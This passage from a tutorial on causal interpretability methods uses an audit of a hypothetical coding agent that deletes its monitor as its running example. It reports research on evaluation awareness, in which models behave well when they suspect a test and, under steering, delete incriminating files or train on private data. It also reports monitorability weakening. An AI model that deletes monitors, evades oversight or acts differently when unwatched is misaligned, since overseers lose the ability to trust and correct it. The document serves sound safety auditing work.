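normalised recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the clean run is a task with a deadline and the corrupted run is the same task without one. The auditor measures the model's raw score for the delete command minus its raw score for the best alternative. This difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run. When the auditor copies one layer's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, the difference there rises to 2.0. The recovery is (2.0 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so those activations are enough to restore three quarters of the deadline's effect on the difference.

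The recovery figure depends on the measure used. If the agent had only these two commands to choose from, the same scores would correspond to probabilities of deletion of about 95%, 27% and 88%, and the recovery would be 0.90. Recovery can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. It becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together, because the formula then divides by a very small number.

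Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, meaning whether the activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests necessity, meaning whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablation is also a test of necessity. The two tests can disagree, as three versions of the toy network show, in all of which a and b both copy the coin:

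| Output rule | Copy a from a heads run into a tails run | Copy a from a tails run into a heads run |
|---|---|---|
| a | Output changes to 1 | Output changes to 0 |
| a or b | Output changes to 1 | Output stays at 1 |
| a and b | Output stays at 0 | Output changes to 0 |

If a model computes "a or b", unit a is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, while if it computes "a and b", unit a is necessary but not sufficient. An investigator who tests only for sufficiency or only for necessity will therefore miss some components that matter.

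### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction d to the residual stream, so that x becomes x + αd. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers often compute d as the difference between two average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. This gives a candidate direction for every layer and token position. Researchers then choose one, sometimes by a statistical criterion and sometimes by picking the one with the strongest effect on behaviour. The second approach exaggerates the effect unless they measure it again on new prompts.

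Ablating a direction sets the activations' component along it to zero, so it changes nothing in a run where that component is already zero. Steering by subtracting the direction shifts the activations by the same amount whatever the component's size. In a run with no trace of the concept, this makes the component negative, and the model may behave as though it had evidence against the concept.

Researchers can't easily tell beforehand which directions will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how much activations differed between positive and negative examples and how well steering worked. Tan and colleagues (2024), cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), found that a direction that works on average can fail on some inputs or have the reverse effect.

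### Does a model behave well because it suspects a test?

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 artificial scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But more than 80% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, in which case it might behave worse in real use. Alternatively, training may have made it better behaved and, separately, better at spotting tests. Observation could not show which explanation was correct, because there were no cases of misbehaviour to compare with the good behaviour.

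Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes an attempt to answer this question by steering. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They computed the other four from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get a large effect without garbling the text, and discarded any responses that were still garbled.

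Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often in these scenarios. The effect on misbehaviour was less consistent, and it differed between this test and two others:

| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misbehaves, no steering | Misbehaves with a direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
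| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the other features. This reduced mentions of testing by less and produced no misbehaviour. If each control ran on all 100 prompts, there were about 1,000 control runs, so a misbehaviour rate of 8% or 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a rate of 1% could easily be. The random features are not a fair comparison for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those directions to a standard length.

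Individual transcripts suggest that the model may have suspected a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, it deleted the files. However, it did so without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have degraded its reasoning. Confusion is a less plausible explanation in another case, in which the steered model wrote that it was violating a data policy by training on private user data, and did it anyway to improve its results.

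In the second example, which used longer simulated conversations, steering along several directions increased behaviour that an AI auditor rated as concerning. The largest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own.

Steering shows that a feature can affect behaviour, but the effect may occur only at activation levels that are rare in ordinary runs. Anthropic therefore also tested whether it could predict behaviour from natural variation in the four features that had grown stronger on misalignment tests during training. It collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from an earlier version of the model, which mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved without steering. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour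 better than chance, but only weakly. Steering also increased misbehaviour more in this version than in the final model, sometimes to a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness explains part of the improvement in behaviour during training and that the rest is independent of it.

Together these experiments are good evidence that evaluation awareness caused some of the good behaviour in the artificial scenarios, but they do not establish how much. Subtracting one direction may leave part of the awareness intact, which would make the measured effect too small. The directions might also contain something related to ethical behaviour, which would make the measured effect too large. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it is unlikely, because the prompts used to compute the directions do not mention good or bad conduct. Even a large effect would not imply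 deliberate deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

Steering in the opposite direction helps to explain why models mention tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) strengthened the internal representation of evaluation awareness in four models. This made them mention tests more often, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

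### Evaluation awareness in 2026

Evaluation awareness has since become more common. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company said this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of simulated conversations involving Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. A judge model scored how far Mythos 5.2 had treated each situation as a test and let this "shape a substantive choice". The score was high for 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction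 or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since Karvonen and colleagues' warning about causal claims based on a tool's output applies here too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, made a similar point in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

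This figure shows how often the idea came up, but not whether it changed what the model did. It also makes observation less useful, because if 96 of 100 runs mention a test, an auditor has only four others to compare them with.

### Why realistic prompts are a poor substitute

Auditors could instead try to make tests so realistic that models do not suspect they are being tested, and greater realism does help. AISI built a simulation, based on the open-source auditing tool Petri, of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models raised the possibility of a test much less often in this simulation than in Petri itself.

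Making a prompt more realistic changes too much to isolate the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested. It usually also changes the length of the task, the amount of detail and the temptation to misbehave. If the model then behaves worse, any of these changes could be the reason. The model may also still suspect a test even if it stops mentioning one.

Simply telling a model that it is being watched can noticeably change its behavior. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they were told about a monitor, 凤凰网 reports. It is harder to get a model to act as if nobody is watching, because a model that already treats its situation as monitored may continue to do so even when told otherwise.

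The best evidence in favour of prompts comes from *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which uses a model with a planted marker that shows up in its output when it appears to be in an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero, and prompts worked better than steering. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated. But an ordinary model has no such marker, so an auditor cannot check whether it believed the statement. Trying both methods makes sense, with more confidence in the result if they change behaviour in the same way.

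Outside auditors often cannot use steering to test for a cause, because it requires access to the model's activations. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that external evaluators need this access to run such tests, and cites steering on Claude Mythos Preview as an example of what the access makes possible.

### Activations outside their normal range

A large steering vector can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and behaviour in that state may reveal little about ordinary runs. Garbled text is the most obvious sign. Other signs are failure at easy tasks and a sudden jump in the steered behaviour at a certain steering strength. Researchers can also check whether the altered activations fall within the range they see in unaltered runs.

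Anthropic discarded garbled responses, but this excludes only the most severely damaged ones. Fluent responses would pass the filter even if the model had stopped considering the consequences of its actions.

Random directions of the same length help to measure the damage that remains. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model called OLMo towards or away from social events in stories. At one steering strength, a random direction reduced the rate of social events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with no steering, adding the chosen direction increased the rate by about 17 points, and subtracting it reduced the rate by about 24. Compared with the random direction, the changes were about +24 and −18 points. The chosen direction clearly had an effect of its own, but about a quarter of the apparent reduction came from disturbing the model.

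One random direction may be unusual, however. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions, and its average results barely depended on which one served as the control. It also found that the average effect dropped from 4.9 standardised units to almost exactly zero when the researchers reversed the coding of the answers. An auditor who tried only one coding could easily mistake control over an answer label for control over the behaviour.

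### Side effects on other behaviour

An intervention can change more than the investigator intended, even when the model remains coherent. For example, subtracting a "fiction" direction might make a model more likely to follow instructions in general. It would then follow harmful instructions more often, even if it still recognised the test.

Random directions are a poor check for this, because few of them correspond to anything as specific as obedience. Investigators also need matched directions, computed in the same way for other concepts that might explain the result. For example, *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered the open model GPT-OSS-20b along features related to scheming, which increased its evaluation awareness. Features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, increased it by a similar amount. If the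 paper had tested only the scheming features, it might have concluded that scheming had a special link to evaluation awareness.

The side effects of steering can look like misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model leads to misbehaviour well outside the subject of that change. A rise in misbehaviour under steering is therefore not enough to show that the model was hiding bad intentions. Investigators should also measure other behaviours, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests or follows ordinary instructions correctly.

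### Backup components

An ablation that has no effect can also mislead. Return to the version of the toy network whose output is "a or b", in which both units copy the coin:

| Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Set a to 0 | 100% |
| Set b to 0 | 100% |
| Set both to 0 | 50% |

An investigator who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Resample ablation would have suggested that a affects the output. If a takes its value from another flip, the network is still correct on every heads flip, because b is 1. On tails flips b is 0, so the output equals the resampled a and is correct half the time. Overall accuracy falls to 75%. Copying a from a heads run into a tails run, which is a sufficiency test, would also have shown this effect.

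Both units in this network work all the time, but a real model may also contain components that do little until another one fails. Wang and colleagues found an example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 small predicts which of two people's names completes a sentence. When they ablated the attention heads that mainly supply the name, other heads made up for much of the loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt.

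Investigators can detect a backup by checking whether other components change their output after an ablation, or by ablating components in groups. Group ablation requires some idea of which groups to try, since even 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs. Possible backups also complicate the results of the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, which subtracted one direction at a time. When subtracting a direction did not increase misbehaviour, the model may still have recognised the test through another direction.

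### Dormant pathways

Patching a direction can also produce exactly the expected change through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), where a subspace is a direction or a set of directions. Their argument works in a three-unit version of the toy network.

Units a and b both copy the coin, and a third unit, d, is 0 on every flip. The output is

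y = a + 2d.

In ordinary runs d is always 0, so a alone determines the output. Patching b therefore doesn't change the output, and neither does patching d, since that only replaces one 0 with another.

Now suppose an investigator patches the direction halfway between b and d. This replaces the sum b + d with its value from another run and leaves the difference b − d alone. In a heads run, b is 1 and d is 0, so the sum and the difference are both 1. In a tails run the sum is 0. Patching from tails into heads therefore requires b + d = 0 and b − d = 1, which gives b = 1/2 and d = −1/2. The output becomes

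y = 1 + 2 × (−1/2) = 0,

which is the answer for tails. Patching from heads into tails likewise changes the output from 0 to 1. The recovery is perfect in both cases, although unit a, which does all the work in ordinary runs, has not changed at all.

The patch works because the chosen direction combines b, which varies with the coin, and d, which can affect the output. The investigator could discover this by noticing that d has taken a value it never has in ordinary runs, or by patching the two parts of the direction separately and finding that neither has any effect. Makelov and colleagues found such cases in real language models, including in the task with two names.

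*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes this interpretation. It argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most people would find reasonable, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every explanation that combines active and inactive parts, because concepts in real networks are often spread over many units and no particular way of dividing up a direction is obviously correct. But the arithmetic of the toy example still holds, so perfect recovery alone does not show that a model normally uses the patched direction. An auditor who claims to have found a behaviour's usual cause, and not just a way to change it, should check that every part of the direction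 varies in ordinary runs.

### Finding a cause and choosing where to intervene

The place where an experiment locates a behaviour's cause seems like the best place to change it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added noise to a model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the correct fact. The effects were concentrated in MLPs in the middle layers, and the researchers developed a method for changing facts by editing the weights there.

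Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the restoration experiment did not help predict the best layer to edit when replacing a fact. Some layers were generally better to edit than others, but knowing the results for a particular fact improved the prediction very little beyond that. Edits often succeeded in layers where the experiment had suggested the fact was not stored. Makelov and colleagues later proposed that such edits can succeed because an edit, like a patch, can work through a dormant pathway.

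More recent results are mixed. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues located the components that look up a fact, rather than those that only help to output it. Edits to the lookup components were more robust than edits at locations chosen by other methods. For example, the model was less likely to reveal the old fact when asked for it in a different format. Locating a mechanism can therefore help with editing, but whether it does depends on the method used to locate it and on what counts as a successful edit.

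An auditor therefore needs separate tests of the two claims. If patching shows that a certain layer carries the deadline's effect on the coding agent, the developer still has to test whether changing that layer prevents deletions. If changing a different layer prevents them, that is not evidence that the deletions began there.

### A minimum design for a steering experiment

Suppose the auditor thinks the coding agent leaves its monitor alone in tests partly because it recognises them. The auditor has a candidate direction for evaluation awareness and plans to subtract it. A reasonable experiment needs at least the following:

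1. Separate prompts for choosing and testing. The auditor uses one set to choose the layer and the range of strengths, then measures the effect on prompts that played no part in those choices.
2. Random directions of the same length as the candidate. By the same formula as for randomised networks, the ten directions that Anthropic used can give a p-value no lower than 9%, so the auditor should use at least 20.
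3. A few matched directions, for concepts such as fiction, caution and obedience. The auditor computes them in the same way as the candidate and from the same number of prompts.
4. Several strengths, both positive and negative. If the candidate represents evaluation awareness, subtracting more of it should generally increase deletions until the model starts to break down. Adding it should reduce them, provided the agent sometimes deletes the monitor without steering.
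5. Checks on unrelated abilities at every strength, such as whether the agent's code still passes its tests and whether it still follows ordinary instructions.

The controls matter because several explanations predict more deletions, and they differ in what else should happen:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Random directions increase deletions just as much | Steering disturbs the agent |
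| The caution direction has the same effect | The candidate may reduce caution in general |
| Deletions rise only at strengths where the agent's code stops working | Steering damages the agent |
| Deletions rise on the first set of prompts but not the second | The auditor chose a setting that did well by luck |
| Only the candidate increases deletions, and the agent's other abilities are intact | Recognising the test probably restrains the agent |

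If no intervention increases deletions, the auditor should try subtracting several candidate directions together, in case one compensates when another is removed. The auditor should also consider whether the experiment was large enough to detect a small increase. If steering raised the true deletion rate from 0% to 3%, an experiment with 50 prompts would still have about a 22% chance of finding no deletions. With 100 prompts, the chance would be about 5%.

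## Testing a claim about a circuit

A steering experiment can show that recognising a test restrains the coding agent without showing how the agent recognises tests or how that recognition affects its choice of commands. A circuit claim describes these steps by specifying a set of components, the connections between them and what each one computes, so it can be wrong in more ways than a claim that one component matters. If the circuit claim is right, the behaviour should persist when an investigator disables everything outside the circuit. Changing an intermediate result should also change the output in the way the proposed steps imply.

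### A circuit that picks out a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of their names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by subtracting the model's raw score for the wrong name from its raw score for the right one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

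A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues propose that three main groups of attention heads carry out this procedure.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads act at the final word, "to". They pick up this information and turn the next group's attention away from "John", the subject (S) of the sentence.
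- Name mover heads also act at the final word. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two smaller groups detect the repetition in another way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps making the model less confident when it is wrong, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

The researchers found these heads by using path patching to work backwards from the output. Path patching resembles activation patching, but it replaces a component's output only along chosen connections, so it can test whether one head directly affects another. The replacement activations came from sentences with three different names, which have no right answer because no name is repeated.

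"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether name mover heads copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also tested whether the earlier heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. They replaced these heads' output with output from sentences with the name in a different position. This lowered performance at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Output from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position, which ablating them one at a time would not have revealed.

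### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. Let F(M) be the average score difference for the whole model and F(C) the average score difference for the circuit. The circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. This value was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

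Faithfulness can miss part of a mechanism, as the toy network whose output is "a or b" shows. A circuit that contains only a is perfectly faithful, because the network still reports every coin flip correctly when b is 0. But b also contributes to the output in the full network. Two further tests address this:

- A circuit is complete if it continues to match the model after an investigator knocks out the same components, K, in both. |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every choice of K within the circuit. In the toy network, knocking out a leaves the circuit with 50% accuracy and the network with 100%.
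- A circuit is minimal if each of its components makes a difference in at least some conditions. In the larger circuit of a and b, removing b has no effect at first, but it halves accuracy once a is gone.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test completeness only on a sample. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative name movers:

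| Test | Circuit of 26 heads | Simpler circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Completeness gap, random sets and whole groups of heads | Small | Often large |
| Completeness gap, sets chosen to make it as large as possible | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The simpler circuit scores higher on faithfulness, even though it leaves out heads that the model can use. The larger circuit does better on ordinary completeness tests, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit's score and the model's, or 87% of the model's original score. The larger circuit passed the minimality test because every head changed performance by at least 1% in some condition.

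These results support the claim that the circuit can reproduce most of the model's performance on sentences of this kind, and that every head in it contributes. They do not show that the circuit is the whole mechanism. The analysis also leaves the role of the MLPs largely unexplained, because the researchers left them running throughout. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task.

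The circuit did yield a successful prediction. If the model identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not increase the error rate, which was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing about the circuit.

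### Causal scrubbing

Knocking out everything outside the proposed circuit tests the list of components, but only weakly tests what each one computes. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter method. The investigator works out every swap of activations that should not change the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is correct, then makes as many of them as possible at once.

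Suppose a network reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D checks whether A or B succeeded. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. The test works backwards from the output:

1. The investigator picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). D should be true, since both numbers exceed 3.
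2. The investigator draws a random input on which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4), and uses it to work out D's activation.
3. On that input A should be true and B false. The investigator therefore computes A from another random input whose first number exceeds 3, and B from one whose second number does not.
4. Anything irrelevant under the hypothesis, such as C's output or the third number, comes from an unrelated random input.
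5. The investigator repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the network's average performance with its normal performance.

After the swaps, the network is working with pieces of several different inputs. If its performance doesn't drop, the pieces have preserved the information that matters. A drop means that at least one swap removed something the network was using.

Passing the test shows that, on the dataset tested, the network does not need the information that the hypothesis leaves out. The investigator may still have described the remaining information incorrectly, because the test depends only on which inputs the hypothesis groups together. In the translation example, where every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" group the sentences identically, so they would get the same score. Redwood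 Research accepts that the method cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

A vague hypothesis can also pass too easily. If it implies that every component depends on every detail of the input, it permits no swaps, and performance cannot fall. To avoid this, investigators can start with a broad hypothesis and make it more specific in steps, measuring how much performance drops at each step. Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Under one hypothesis, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened.

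### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing relies on swaps that should preserve behaviour. An interchange intervention can also make a swap that should change it. The investigator predicts the new output beforehand using a higher-level causal model, which is a simple algorithm whose variables the investigator can set directly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task from psychology. A person or network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "no" otherwise. One possible algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then checks whether L equals R.

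To test whether certain activations play the role of R, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a base input on which both pairs match, so that L = 1, R = 1 and the answer is "yes".
2. Choose a source input on which the right pair does not match, so that R = 0.
3. Run the network on the base input, but take the candidate activations from the source run.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. With L = 1 and R = 0, its answer is "no", so the network should now say "no" as well.

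The investigator repeats this with many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Some swaps should not change the answer, for instance when the right pair matches in both inputs but the objects are different.

When a network and an algorithm agree under all such interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger (2025) uses the theory of causal abstraction as a common language for activation patching, causal scrubbing, steering and several other methods.

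The variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers found no direct match between neurons and variables, but after rotating the activation space, they could match each variable to a set of directions. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers.

A high score shows that, on the inputs tested, changing these activations has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm. This is stronger evidence than showing that the activations matter. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the network and the algorithm as wholes does not establish where each variable is in the network. To establish that, the investigator also has to match each variable to its own block of the network. The investigator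 also has to think of the right algorithm, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there.

### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation of a network may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and then combine the results. Their network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could list all its circuits and see which explanations passed.

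"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, about 536 different assignments of logic gates to units were consistent with each circuit, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The paper also tests two chosen algorithms by looking for them in the network. Both fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's units.

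When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. The medians are undercounts because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

XOR probably exaggerates the problem, because its four input combinations provide little data for ruling out explanations. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the options to one either. Nobody can list every valid circuit in a large language model, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why.

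Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about circuit discovery in general: an ablation that changes the behaviour is "not yet a unique localisation".

### Mappings that do the computing

Interchange interventions have a further problem when the investigator may use any mapping between activations and variables. In a simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues, a network for the pairs task has two units. Unit u is 1 when the left pair matches, and unit v is 1 when the final answer is "yes". The output copies v, so changing u has no effect on the output.

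An investigator who wants to find the algorithm with L and R can still do so by defining L as u, and R as 1 when u and v are equal and 0 otherwise. This R always correctly indicates whether the right pair matches. When both pairs match, u and v are both 1. Changing L to 0 while keeping R at 1 then requires changing v to 0 as well, because u and v must stay equal. The output changes from "yes" to "no", as the algorithm predicts.

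The network's output never depends on u, but every such test succeeds because the mapping computes the comparison that the investigator attributes to the network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, if the mapping between the two is unrestricted and some fairly mild assumptions hold. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that each layer can produce every possible output if its activations are set suitably, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

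The researchers also tested this in practice, using a flexible neural network as the mapping. On a version of the task with two names, they matched an algorithm to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and interchange intervention accuracy was 100%. But on the pairs task, accuracy stayed near 50%, roughly what guessing would give, for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping.

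### Narrowing down the explanations

One response is to allow only simple mappings, usually linear ones. A rotation could not have produced the R in the example above, because "u equals v" is not a linear function of u and v. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the names task, linear mappings reached high accuracy only as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently flexible mapping worked from the start.

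The restriction to linear mappings needs its own justification, because a network might store a variable in a non-linear form, as small recurrent networks sometimes do. Geiger and colleagues know of no confirmed case in a pretrained large language model, which makes linear mappings a reasonable default. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for trusting linear mappings, and found that these too sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Simple mappings also don't guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without any flexible mapping.

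A more demanding test is whether the explanation holds for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently fit the training examples without capturing how the model works.

Geiger and colleagues accept that even an odd mapping gives an investigator a way to control the network, and that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that the algorithm is always a good explanation of the network's behavior. If a child solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing L and R, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. An explanation that can't be used to predict such cases doesn't capture what the child learned. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a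 model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in another currency.

Transfer is probably the most useful of these requirements for an audit, because the auditor wants to know whether the explanation holds on new inputs. But a test of transfer covers only the inputs that someone thinks to try.

The auditor can also accept that several explanations will remain. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have to tolerate similar cases. The auditor can then report what the remaining explanations have in common. Suppose five circuits fit the coding agent's deletions equally well, and in all five, information about the deadline reaches the step at which the agent plans its edits. The auditor can safely use that shared claim. If only two of the five also involve a representation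 of oversight, the auditor cannot say whether the agent was trying to avoid oversight.

### Attribution graphs

The components in Wang and colleagues' circuit came without labels, and working out what each head did took many separate experiments. Attribution graphs instead trace connections between features that usually have short descriptions. To get these features, researchers build a replacement model, which approximates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe how one such method, Circuit Tracer (2025), works:

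1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLPs using a small number of active features at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The original attention heads stay in place.
2. They run the replacement model on a single prompt and record which features are active.
3. They hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their values for that prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear.
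4. They calculate these effects, remove the weak ones and draw the rest as a graph that leads from the prompt to the output.

The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = z_s Σ_ℓ r_t · J_ℓ w_(s,ℓ),

where z_s is how active the source is, w_(s,ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, J_ℓ describes how the network carries that vector to the target's position, and r_t is the direction the target reads. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads.

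For the coding agent, a graph might show a "deadline" feature that activates a "slow code" feature, which raises the score of the delete command. The graph describes the replacement model precisely, but it may not be true of the agent, because the transcoder only approximates the MLPs and can miss part of the mechanism. The graph also cannot explain why a head attended to the deadline, because it is computed with attention held fixed.

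The auditor therefore has to test the graph on the original model. One way is to take the directions that the deadline feature writes, subtract them from the original model's residual stream, let everything afterwards run normally, and measure both the slow-code feature and the score of the delete command. If both fall by about as much as the graph predicts, that supports the proposed path. If the score falls but the slow-code feature does not change, the deadline affects the score through some other route. If neither changes, the connection may exist only in the replacement model, or a backup mechanism may have compensated. As in any steering experiment, the auditor also needs to run the test with random features of the same strength for comparison. A successful test applies to only one prompt, so the auditor would need to repeat it on others before making a general claim.

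### Comparing methods and scoring circuits

Researchers have automated much of the search for circuits. One method, ACDC, starts at the output and patches connections one at a time, deleting those with little effect. Edge attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effects of all connections at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates can be wrong when components interact.

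The MIB benchmark (2025) compares methods on standard tasks, both those that look for circuits and those that look for individual causal variables. For circuits, it combines faithfulness scores across tasks and settings, which is fairer than letting each research team choose its own examples. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit is complete, since the simpler circuit for the names task scored higher than the more complete one. A good score is a reason to try a method, but any circuit the method finds in a particular model still needs its own tests.

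Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate interpretability claims on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two |
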